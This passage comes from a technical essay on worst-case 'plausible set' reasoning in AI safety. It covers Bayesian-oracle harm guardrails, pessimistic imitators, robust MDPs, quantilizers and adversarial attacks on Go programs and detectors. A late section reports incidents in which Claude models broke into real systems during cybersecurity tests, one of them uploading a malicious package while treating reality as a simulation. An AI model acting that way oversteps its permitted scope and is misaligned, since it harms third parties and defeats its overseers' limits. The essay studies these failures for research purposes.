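A designer can use the same kind of set to check another agent's actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a guardrail that estimates how likely an action is to cause harm, using the still-plausible theory under which harm is most likely. The guardrail blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a cutoff.

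The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced this rule for models of a human demonstrator. The table applies the rule to four invented theories about an action.

| Theory | Posterior | Share of the total so far | Predicted chance of harm |
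|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 2% |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 30% |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 90% |

At $\alpha=0.01$ all four theories remain in the set and the worst-case estimate is 90 percent. At $\alpha=0.05$ theory D drops out and the estimate is 30 percent. At $\alpha=0.1$ only A and B remain and the estimate is 2 percent. The ordinary Bayesian average over all four is 5.4 percent, so taking the worst case over a narrow set can be less cautious than averaging. With a cutoff of 5 percent, a guardrail that uses the average would block the action, while the worst-case guardrail with $\alpha=0.1$ would allow it.

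Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate never falls below the true chance of harm for any action. The proof again uses the fact that the posterior probability of the true theory is unlikely to fall far. If that theory has a prior of 0.01 and $\delta=0.01$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0001 for the guarantee to apply.

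This is ten times looser than the 0.00001 that Cohen and Hutter's agent needed in the earlier example, because the guardrail has to keep only the truth in its set, not also a twin with a tenth of the truth's weight. But the guardrail's theories must predict harm explicitly. The designer doesn't have to define harm formally, but some process has to supply data about it, and Bengio and colleagues leave building that process to future work.

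Those data could be wrong. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. Their predictions match until the recording fails, so earlier data can't distinguish them. A guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ probably keeps both theories. If tampering with the records is a harm under the true theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper, for much the same reason that a doomed twin deters an unprecedented event.

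When data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the guardrail can use a simpler rule. It multiplies each theory's posterior by the chance of harm that theory predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product. In the table this is theory C, at 0.024, so the estimate is 30 percent. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so the guardrail chooses another theory only if it predicts more harm. But the proof doesn't show how much data is enough, and data gathered by an agent that changes its behavior aren't independent draws.

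### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has ten binary features that the agent can see. A hidden binary list determines which features count, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features that equal 1. Each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so an arm with exactly that average causes an explosion on half its pulls. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

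An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each setting, with several cutoffs. They compared the two worst-case guardrails with one that averages over the posterior and one that uses the true theory.

With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The simpler rule for independent data was about as conservative as this guardrail with a low $\alpha$.

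Even the guardrail that used the true model allowed many explosions at a cutoff of 10 percent. The cutoff applies to each step, and a 10 percent risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93 percent chance of an explosion. To keep the risk for a whole episode at 10 percent, the cutoff would have to be about 0.4 percent.

The agent's prior treats all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely, so the theorem gives 99 percent assurance only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.00001, and none above about 0.001. In a separate test without guardrails, the estimates were at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. However, this good overall record came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50 percent, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low.

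The experiment doesn't show that worst-case reasoning does better than Bayesian averaging, but its setup made such an advantage hard to show. The hidden lists were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the Bayesian average was as well calibrated as it could be. The experiment didn't test a prior that gives the truth too little weight, and worst-case reasoning did better with that kind of prior on the trap bandits.

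### Attempts at practical versions

Three later proposals keep parts of these designs and drop others.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator applies worst-case reasoning to models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. If one model gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, and another gives each 0.5, the imitator goes left with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the demonstrator.

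*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes this imitator as the reference model for the KL penalty that developers use to train language models. An ordinary learned imitator may give a sizable probability to something the demonstrator would never do, because it is uncertain, and the penalty is then too weak. The pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, provided its set of plausible models includes the demonstrator, so the penalty is at least as strong as one based on the demonstrator. But if the plausible models disagree completely, the imitator gives every action a probability of zero. The penalty is then infinite for every policy, and a human has to step in.

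*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) keeps the mentor but drops the posterior. It objects that Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee compares the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current position, so an agent that has already caused a disaster can meet the guarantee by doing as well as the mentor would in the same situation. The objection is right about that guarantee, but the precedent theorem separately limits the chance of the agent reaching such a situation.

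Their own benchmark is a mentor who starts in the same state as the agent. The agent asks for help when its present state is unlike any it has seen. They prove that both its regret and the number of times it asks for help grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$, even if some mistakes are irreversible and there are infinitely many states. The proof assumes a measure of similarity under which what is right in one state is a good guide to what is right in similar states. When states have $n$ dimensions, the regret grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, the average regret per step over a million steps is 0.03 in one dimension and 0.53 in ten.

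*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals. Its guardrail would raise a warning if an action could lead to harm under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals, so the plausible set would also contain interpretations of those goals.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat that predictor more formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, but their guardrail averages over the posterior instead of using the worst case. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by a set amount compared with saying nothing. For example, doubling the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 percent raises the log-odds by about 0.69. The rule assumes that saying nothing is safe. A network can learn to approximate a posterior average directly, whereas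 finding the set of plausible theories is much harder, according to the 2024 paper.

The new theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides risks. It bounds the probability of this by multiplying how common such predictors are among those with similar training loss by how much training favors them. Neither quantity can be computed directly, and no experiment has tested the bound yet. The theorem does not cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data, which the worst-case guardrail was designed to catch.

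## One decision under each definition

Suppose the delivery robot has a record of 100 trips, 2 of which failed, and must choose how to make the next one. At a failure probability of $p$, the main road is still worth $10-110p$, the footpath $4-14p$ and the depot 0. A robot that plans for the worst plausible $p$ therefore switches from the road to the footpath when that $p$ exceeds 0.0625, and from the footpath to the depot when it exceeds about 0.286.

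### A range around the record and a mixture of hypotheses

A distributionally robust agent starts from the observed failure rate of 0.02 and lets $p$ exceed it by at most $r$. Because a trip either succeeds or fails, every kind of ball around the estimate is a range of $p$. An $r$ of 0.10 corresponds to a KL radius of about 0.12 or a chi-squared radius of about 0.51.

An infra-Bayesian agent starts from partial hypotheses. If it gives a weight of 0.9 to "$p$ is at most 0.05" and 0.1 to "$p$ may be anything", it scores the road at $0.9\times4.5-0.1\times100=-5.95$ and the footpath at $0.9\times3.3-0.1\times10=1.97$. Aryal and colleagues treat this weighted mixture and the unweighted union as two operations that a designer can nest inside each other. The last row of the table uses only the union.

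| Plausible set | Worst $p$ | Road | Footpath | Depot | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record, $r=0.03$ | 0.05 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 0 | road |
| Record, $r=0.10$ | 0.12 | −3.2 | 2.32 | 0 | footpath |
| Record, $r=0.30$ | 0.32 | −25.2 | −0.48 | 0 | depot |
| Weighted mixture | 0.145 (average) | −5.95 | 1.97 | 0 | footpath |
| Union | 1 | −100 | −10 | 0 | depot |

The mixture gives the same scores as a single worst value of 0.145, the weighted average of 0.05 and 1. The robot would take the road if the weight on "anything" were below about 1.3 percent, and would stay at the depot if it were above about 25 percent.

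The record doesn't determine $r$ either. For 2 failures in 100 trips, the usual one-sided 95 percent confidence limit is about 0.062, just below the value at which the robot switches from the road to the footpath. The 99 percent limit is about 0.08, so a designer who chooses that confidence level gets a robot that takes the footpath.

### One bad day in ten

For a single trip, a robust MDP with the same range of $p$ gives the same answers. It also gives the same answers for each of ten identical trips if $p$ can be at its worst on all of them. The answers change if the designer limits how often $p$ can be at its worst.

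*Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes such a limit, called Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice, under which the transition probabilities may depart from their nominal values only a fixed number of times. Suppose $p$ is 0.02 on every trip except at most one, when it can rise to 0.32. The robot learns afterwards whether the bad trip has happened. An ordinary trip is worth 7.8 by road and 3.72 by footpath.

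The robot can plan backwards from the last trip. If the bad trip hasn't happened by then, the footpath might be worth −0.48, so the robot stays at the depot. With two trips left, the footpath guarantees 3.72. If today is ordinary, the robot gets 3.72 and stays at the depot tomorrow. If today is the bad trip, it gets −0.48 now and 7.8 by road tomorrow, for a total of 7.32. With eight trips left, the road guarantees 29.4 and the footpath only 26.04.

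Until the bad trip has passed, the robot takes the road when eight or more trips are left, takes the footpath when two to seven are left, and stays at the depot when only one is left. After the bad trip, it always takes the road. Its guarantee for all ten trips is 45, whereas a robot that allows $p=0.32$ on every trip always stays at the depot and gets 0.

This depends on the robot knowing how many departures have occurred. A robot that sees only a failed delivery can't tell whether $p$ was 0.02 or 0.32.

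### Hidden costs instead of failure probabilities

A quantilizer in the same position has a proxy reward of 10, 4 and 0, which ignores failures, and a base distribution that takes the road 5 percent of the time, the footpath 80 percent, and stays at the depot 15 percent. If the base's expected hidden cost is at most $k$, the guarantee is

$$
\begin{cases}
10-k/q & \text{for } q\le0.05,\\
4+(0.3-k)/q & \text{for } 0.05\le q\le0.85,\\
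(3.7-k)/q & \text{for } q\ge0.85.
\end{cases}
$$

When $k$ is below 0.3, the best $q$ is 0.05 and the robot always takes the road. When $k$ is between 0.3 and 3.7, the best $q$ is 0.85. When $k$ is above 3.7, the robot's best choice is to imitate the base.

If $p$ is really 0.15, the hidden costs are 16.5 for the road, 2.1 for the footpath and 0 for the depot, and their average under the base is 2.505. With $k$ set to 2.505, the quantilizer takes the footpath about 94 percent of the time and the road about 6 percent. Its guarantee of 1.41 equals its true expected payoff, because all the base's hidden cost comes from the road and the footpath, and the quantilizer takes each of them exactly $1/0.85$ times as often as the base does.

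Always taking the footpath would actually be worth 1.9, but its guarantee is only 0.87. The quantilizer doesn't choose it because it lacks the information that failures cause the hidden costs. If $p$ is the only unknown, the costs of the three options are always in the ratio 110 to 14 to 0. The quantilizer's set contains those costs for every $p$ up to 0.15, but also many others, such as 50.1 on the road alone or 16.7 on the depot alone.

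The depot might have a hidden cost too, so this robot never stays there more often than the base does. At $p=0.32$, the base's expected hidden cost is 5.34. A quantilizer given this figure imitates people and crosses the road 5 percent of the time, while the distributionally robust agent that plans for $p=0.32$ stays at the depot.

### Models that fit the record

A pessimistic Bayesian agent starts with four models, which have failure probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 and equal prior weights. After 2 failures in 100 trips, the first three have posterior probabilities of about 0.768, 0.228 and 0.0046, and the fourth has a probability of less than one in a trillion.

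At $\beta=0.99$ the plausible set contains the first two models, so the robot plans for a failure rate of 0.05 and takes the road. At $\beta=0.999$ the set also contains the third model, and the robot takes the footpath. The robot stays at the depot only if the designer excludes less than a trillionth of the posterior probability. A distributionally robust designer can get the same behavior by setting $r=0.30$, although the record makes such a high failure rate very unlikely.

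If all 100 trips were on the footpath, the record provides less evidence about the road. Suppose the robot also has a model that matches the 0.02 model on the footpath but predicts certain failure on the road, and that this model starts with a hundredth of the 0.02 model's weight. It is a version of the doomed twin that Cohen and Hutter use in their safety proof. The set at $\beta=0.99$ now includes this model, so the road scores −100 and the robot takes the footpath.

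### Translating one definition into another

**Distributions over kernels.** In a *distributionally robust MDP*, the adversary chooses a probability distribution over transition kernels, and each step uses a fresh draw that the agent doesn't see, so only the average kernel matters. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that this is equivalent to a robust MDP over the average kernels if the adversary chooses separately for each state and the set of averages is compact and convex. For example, suppose the failure estimates are 0.01 for summer and 0.03 for winter, weighted equally. For a single route, a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.10 around them gives an upper limit of 0.12, the same as the record with $r=0.10$.

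The equivalence fails if one kernel is drawn and kept. Suppose $p$ is 0 or 0.4 with equal probability, and an order counts only if both of its deliveries succeed. With a fresh draw for each delivery, the chance of success is $0.8^2=0.64$. With one draw for both, it is $(1+0.6^2)/2=0.68$, and the first delivery's outcome is evidence about the second. Finding the best policy for a kernel drawn once is intractable in general, even with two possible kernels whose probabilities are known.

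**Risk aversion.** A robot that is certain that $p=0.02$ can still act as if it doubts that estimate if it scores each route by the average payoff over the worst fraction $\lambda$ of outcomes. Scoring this way is equivalent to letting the adversary multiply a probability by at most $1/\lambda$, so $p$ can rise to $0.02/\lambda$. As $\lambda$ falls, the robot switches from the road to the footpath at $\lambda=0.32$ and then to the depot at $\lambda=0.07$. An observer who sees only one trip can't tell whether the designer distrusted the estimate or was risk-averse.

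Over many trips, the choice of route can depend on whether the designer applies the tail average to each trip or to the total. Suppose the robot commits to one route for 50 trips, with $\lambda=0.2$. If the average is applied to each trip, the robot plans for $p=0.10$, or 5 failures, so the road scores −50 and the footpath 130. If it is applied to the total, the robot plans for the worst fifth of all 50-trip runs, which average only 2.5 failures, so the road scores 225 and the footpath 165. Applying it to the total corresponds to a plausible set that limits the probabilities of whole sequences of trips, which links the trips and makes the set non-rectangular.

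Researchers in online learning use the same kind of cap to restrict an adversary. Kosoy and Pathak point out that the capped distributions form a credal set, so this adversary is a special case of the adversary in a robust bandit. Unlike the learner in a robust bandit, the online learner knows the set in advance.

**Mixtures of hypotheses.** The infra-Bayesian robot's mixture matches a range with an upper limit of 0.145 for one trip, but not for a series. Compare two plans for $N$ trips, each of which uses one route until the first failure and then stays at the depot. Under "anything", the worst case is an immediate failure. The plans therefore score

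$$\text{road: } 81\,(1-0.95^N)-10,\qquad \text{footpath: } 59.4\,(1-0.95^N)-1.$$

From 11 trips on, the road plan scores higher, but a robot whose range goes up to 0.145 prefers the footpath plan at every $N$. The mixture counts the disaster once, with a weight of 0.1, while the range lets the adversary raise the risk on every trip.

**Hidden costs.** A quantilizer's problem is a one-step robust MDP with known transitions and uncertain rewards. The expected return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the agent collects it. Because this sum is linear in the rewards, a compact set of rewards always allows a stationary optimal policy, even if the set isn't rectangular. An uncertain $p$ can be treated as an uncertain reward on a single trip, but not on a longer task, because there $p$ also affects where the robot goes next.

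Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that a KL penalty toward a reference policy also amounts to a worst case over rewards. For a single choice with reference distribution $D$ and a penalty of $\tau$ times the KL divergence, the adversary may subtract any $c(a)$ that satisfies

$$\sum_a D(a)\,e^{c(a)/\tau}\le1.$$

With the robot's base distribution and $\tau=5$, the best policy chooses the road 16 percent of the time, the footpath 77 percent and the depot 7 percent. The adversary subtracts 5.8 from the road's value and adds 0.2 to the footpath's and 4.2 to the depot's, which makes all three worth 4.2.

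This set contains no purely harmful change, because the sum exceeds 1 whenever no $c(a)$ is negative and at least one is positive. The true failure costs at $p=0.15$ therefore lie outside the set, and the robot gets 0.43 instead of its apparent guarantee of 4.2. A designer can cover those costs by adding a fixed allowance of about 5.0 to every option's possible cost, which lowers the guarantee to about −0.8 without changing the policy. The quantilizer's set includes purely harmful costs without such an allowance.

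**Surviving models.** When a pessimistic Bayesian agent acts for itself instead of asking a mentor, its choice at any moment matches that of a maximin agent whose set contains the models the pessimistic agent has kept. But no fixed set reproduces the pessimistic agent's behavior over time, because each observation can change which models it keeps. Plain maximin also has no equivalent of asking a mentor.

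### The definitions compared

| | What varies | What anchors the set | What sets its size | Behavior at the smallest size | Behavior at the largest size | Does experience shrink the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributionally robust optimization | Distribution of outcomes | Recorded data | Radius $r$, $\rho$ or $\varepsilon$ | Maximizes expected value under the estimate | Guards only against the worst outcome the set allows | Yes, if the designer recomputes it with a smaller radius |
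| Robust MDP | Transition kernel | Nominal kernel | Radius for each row, or a budget across rows or steps | Follows the nominal kernel's best policy | Plans for the worst next state at every step | Only if the designer estimates it again |
| Quantilizer | Hidden costs | Base distribution | Cost limit $k$, which determines the best $q$ | Takes the highest-scoring action in the base | Imitates the base | No |
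| Infra-Bayesian agent | Whatever each hypothesis leaves open | Prior over partial hypotheses | Looseness and weight of the hypotheses | Acts as an ordinary Bayesian | Judges every action by the worst conceivable result | Evidence can eliminate a hypothesis, but the gaps in the others remain |
| Pessimistic Bayesian agent | Complete world-model | Posterior over models | Share $\beta$ of the posterior | Trusts the most probable model | Leaves most decisions to its mentor | Usually, but models that differ only about untried actions can remain |

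## When the set is too narrow

A plausible set is *too narrow* if it omits the true scenario and adding that scenario would have changed the agent's choice. Suppose the delivery robot plans for failure probabilities up to 0.05, so it takes the main road with a guarantee of 4.5. If the true probability is 0.06, the guarantee is false, because the road is worth only 3.4. But a robot that planned for 0.06 would also take the road, so the set isn't too narrow for this decision. If the true probability is 0.15, the set is too narrow, because a robot that had included this value would have taken the footpath.

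When adding the true scenario changes the agent's choice, the new choice is always better. Suppose the agent switches from action $a$ to action $b$. It originally chose $a$, so $b$'s worst case was no higher than $a$'s. Adding a scenario can't raise $b$'s worst case, so the agent switches only if the true scenario becomes $a$'s worst case. The true value of $a$ is then lower than $b$'s new worst case, which is at most the true value of $b$. This argument applies to adding only the true scenario, but a designer who widens a set usually adds many false scenarios too, and those can make the choice worse.

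### Too small, or varying the wrong thing

A larger radius fixes only some omissions. Suppose the city starts fining robots 6 for every trip on the footpath, and the failure probability is still 0.02. The road is then worth 7.8, the footpath −2.28 and the depot 0. A robot whose set allows only failure probabilities to vary takes the road if it plans for a probability of 0.05. If it plans for 0.12, it takes the footpath and pays the fine. The extra caution makes the result worse because no failure probability represents a fine.

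The basic model in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* has this limitation because it varies the transition kernel but holds the rewards fixed. A set can also vary the right quantity in too few ways. For example, the KL ball around 40 clean trips contains no failures at any radius. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of more than 60 test tasks, disturbs what agents observe, the actions they carry out, their rewards and the dynamics of their environment, any of which a designer could leave fixed. The results exposed deficiencies in current learning algorithms.

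Other agents can respond to the robot's policy. Suppose a thief watches the robot and waits on whichever route the robot uses more, which raises the failure probability there from 0.02 to 0.32. A robot that plans for a failure probability of at most 0.05 always takes the road and averages −25.2 per trip. A robot that plans for 0.32 on both routes stays at the depot and gets 0. Neither set of scenarios includes the thief's rule, which makes the failure probability depend on how often the robot uses each route. A robot that knew the rule could take the road on 49 percent of trips and the footpath on 51 percent, and average about 3.6.

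### How far the value can fall below the floor

*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) states the usual condition for the performance floor to hold in a robust MDP: the true transition probabilities for every state and action lie within a known distance of the estimate. Small violations can cause large losses over many steps.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent's return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose every row of the true kernel is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the same row in some kernel $P$ in the set. Because $P$ is in the set, the agent's floor is at most its return under $P$. To bound how far the true return can fall below the floor, it is therefore enough to bound how much the same policy's return can differ between $P$ and the true kernel.

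Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, do this by tracking how much the two worlds still have in common. At each step, the two distributions over states keep at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of their overlap, so after $t$ steps they still share at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. At worst, the agent expected a reward of 1 on the rest and gets 0. The total shortfall is then at most

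$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\bigr]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

Textbooks often give the simpler bound $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which comes from replacing $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$ with $t\varepsilon$. This replacement overstates the loss on long tasks. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the value used in the table, the estimated loss at every step after the hundredth is more than the whole reward for that step.

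| $\gamma$ | Largest possible return | Simple bound on the shortfall | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The tighter bound still allows a large gap between predicted and actual return for an agent that plans far ahead. No better bound exists, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches this one. An agent sits in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and its model predicts that it will stay there forever. In reality, it has a 1 percent chance at each step of slipping into a state that gives 0 and that it can never leave. At $\gamma=0.99$, the model predicts a discounted return of 100, but the agent gets about 50.3 on average.

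Errors in rewards do less damage. If the transitions are right but every reward is 0.01 lower than predicted, the same agent loses only 1 out of 100. A 1 percent leak is hard to rule out from data, because an observer needs 299 observations of a state and action, all without a leak, to be 95 percent confident that its leak is below 1 percent.

These are upper limits. A robot that can recover from a wrong turn loses far less than one that falls into a trap, and most errors in a kernel don't lead to traps.

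### Why optimizers find the gaps

A frozen canal may look like a robot's best route because it has no traffic, but others may be avoiding it because the ice is thin. If the plausible set has no scenario with thin ice, the robot's worst-case calculation will count the lack of traffic as a benefit without counting the risk of falling through.

Suppose the robot can choose among 100 routes. For 90 of them, the set contains every real hazard, and their worst-case scores are random, spread evenly between 0 and 4. The other 10 have a hazard that the set omits, and their scores are random, spread evenly between 0 and 5. The robot would meet an omitted hazard 10 percent of the time if it picked a route at random, but about 90 percent of the time if it picked the route with the highest score. The difference comes from the 10 routes' small advantage in apparent score, without which both methods would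 lead to an omitted hazard 10 percent of the time. Optimizing is therefore dangerous when the thing that makes an action harmful also makes it look good, as with shortcuts, or when the omitted hazard is the action's only drawback.

A test on old data can miss the problem. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the value-loss bound that averages the model's error over the states and actions a particular policy visits. Suppose a model is exactly right in 99 states and completely wrong in one. Its average error is 0.01 under a policy that visits all 100 equally, but approaches 1 under a new policy that heads for the state it gets wrong and stays there. In the trap-bandit experiment, the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior behaved much like the new policy, returning to the trapped arm because that arm gave the highest reward.

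Lobel and Parr also consider an agent that finds the best policy for a wrong model. In the real world, that policy's performance can fall short of the best policy's by up to twice their bound, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate the value of the best one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that, since sharper analysis can't shrink the bound, designers should change the simulator's training objective, and it proposes a minimax objective.

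### Go programs and new opponents

Developers rarely solve a maximin problem exactly for a large system. Instead, they train the system against opponents or disturbances that they hope approximate the worst case, and these act as an implicit plausible set. The board game Go provides a well-documented example of what happens when that set has a gap.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that an adversary trained to beat it won more than 97 percent of games, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. Training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by leading it into a circular pattern of stones that the program misjudged.

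Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the first, KataGo's developer had added hand-written examples of the circular pattern to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary and the defended program took turns improving. For the third, they built a new program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table gives the adversaries' win rates. "Visits" measure how much the defending program searches before each move, and 64 are enough for KataGo to be superhuman.

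| Defense | Earlier adversaries | Adversaries trained against the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of training | a few percent | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

More search reduced KataGo's losses but did not eliminate them. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, the adversary that won 65 percent of games against the first defense still won 27 percent at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained with 6 percent as much compute as KataGo, exploited a weakness unrelated to circular patterns and won 91 percent at 512 visits. KataGo's developer then added positions from both adversaries to its training. A further adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

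The defenses did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a new adversary that had seen none of the intermediate versions won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed adversary took little compute, and they suggest that training against a large enough collection of adversaries might protect a Go program fully. However, finding the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training against them.

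Most of the new adversaries used variations on the circular pattern. People can easily handle all of these variations once someone has explained the defense, but the programs learned to handle only particular ones. A designer who lists "circular patterns" as a plausible scenario may therefore have covered only some of them.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed two kinds of network layer and reduced the original adversary's success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 percent, measured on 24 of the adversary's existing games. The improvement is large, but it was measured against a known opponent, and Tseng and colleagues' defenses also looked good by that measure.

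### Detectors and simulated robots

A set of scenarios can be too narrow because it is small or because it varies the wrong thing. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) trained five detectors of faked images to resist perturbations, which are small changes meant to fool them. After training on one type of perturbation, the detectors missed at most 0.3 percent of images with that type but between 7 and 43 percent of images with two other types. After training on a second type, they missed at most 1.4 percent of images with that type but between 8 and 72 percent of images with two other types.

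*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested two families of perturbation. Training against the second gave no protection against the first. Training against the first did not consistently help against the second, even when the allowed perturbation was four times as large, so a larger radius did not reliably make up for leaving out the second family.

In reinforcement learning, the most harmful attacker depends on the agent. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained agents with six different defenses and tested each against 432 attackers. The strongest 5 percent of attackers overlapped little from one defense to the next. A fixed test suite can therefore make an agent look robust because the suite's attackers are strong mainly against other agents.

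Recent tests are much larger for this reason. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 2,328 attackers for each method and task, and trained them separately against each agent. Earlier work used 30, 50 or 216. If one attacker in a hundred would expose a weakness, a random sample of 30 has a 74 percent chance of missing it, a sample of 216 has an 11 percent chance, and a sample of 2,328 has almost none. But the paper's attackers all came from three families and kept to standard limits on perturbation size, so the test is thorough only within that chosen set.

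Some robustness does carry over to new opponents. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) froze its trained agents on four simulated control tasks and then trained new adversaries against them. Its method, RACER, did better than the other methods on all four tasks. This is the right kind of test, but doing better than other methods doesn't guarantee robustness.

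The strength of training disturbances also matters. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that a single fixed strength tends to be too destructive or too weak, because the effects add up over time. They adjusted the strength to how critical each situation was, so that the task stayed solvable. Their agents coped with a wider range of disturbances than agents trained at a fixed strength, and did not lose performance in ordinary conditions.

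### Models that treated the internet as a simulation

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude language models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. The incidents illustrate the problem only loosely, because the models were not maximin agents and nobody had written down a plausible set for them.

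One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This fits the definition of a set that is too narrow, because the neglected possibility was true and considering it changed the model's choice.

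A narrow set of scenarios explains Claude Mythos 5's behavior less well. The model kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real, and it uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. When Anthropic made the evidence clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and had also been reckless, meaning willing to risk harm to finish a task, which adding a scenario doesn't fix.

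Anthropic's own tests had also never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. The company has since added one and expects that its tests still have other gaps.

### Adding a scenario for everything else

A designer might add a catch-all scenario to cover whatever nobody has thought of. A maximin agent needs an expected payoff for every action in that scenario, so whether the scenario helps depends on the payoffs chosen.

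Suppose crossing the frozen canal has a worst-case value of 6 across the scenarios in the robot's set, but its true value is −20. The table shows three possible catch-alls.

| Plausible set | Canal | Road | Footpath | Depot | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probabilities up to 0.05 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 0 | canal |
| Also: every option may score −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 | no preference |
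| Also: every trip may score −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 | 0 | depot |
| Also: every route without a record may score −50 | −50 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 0 | road |

To move the robot from the canal to the road, the catch-all has to assign the canal a value below 4.5 and below the road's, so it has to include a judgment about which actions are suspect. The first two catch-alls don't include one, and they leave the robot indifferent or idle. The third assigns low values to untried actions, which is roughly what Cohen and Hutter's doomed twins do more carefully. It gets the robot off the ice even if nobody thought of ice. But if the city introduces a fine of 50 for using the road, the robot still takes the road and pays the fine, because the road has a long record and the catch-all only lowers the value of untried actions.

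When other agents are involved, the catch-all also has to limit what they may do. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which an unrestricted adversary sabotaged play by collecting no coins. Every agent tested against it scored zero, so a designer couldn't use the scores to tell which agent was weaker. When the paper's method required adversaries to play rationally, they exposed real weaknesses. But the designer has to decide what counts as rational, and the set excludes any opponent who behaves otherwise.

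The designer also cannot avoid these judgments by listing every possible world, because the agent is too small to store even one of them in full, as *Embedded Agency* notes. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis *anything* does not require such a list, but the designer still has to choose its weight.

Go is a rare case where a complete catch-all is easy to write down. The rules define every legal reply to every move, so "any legal opponent" covers every possible opponent. But that set is far too large to search, and an opponent that KataGo's training never found had no more influence on its play than if it had been excluded from the set.

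## When the set is too broad

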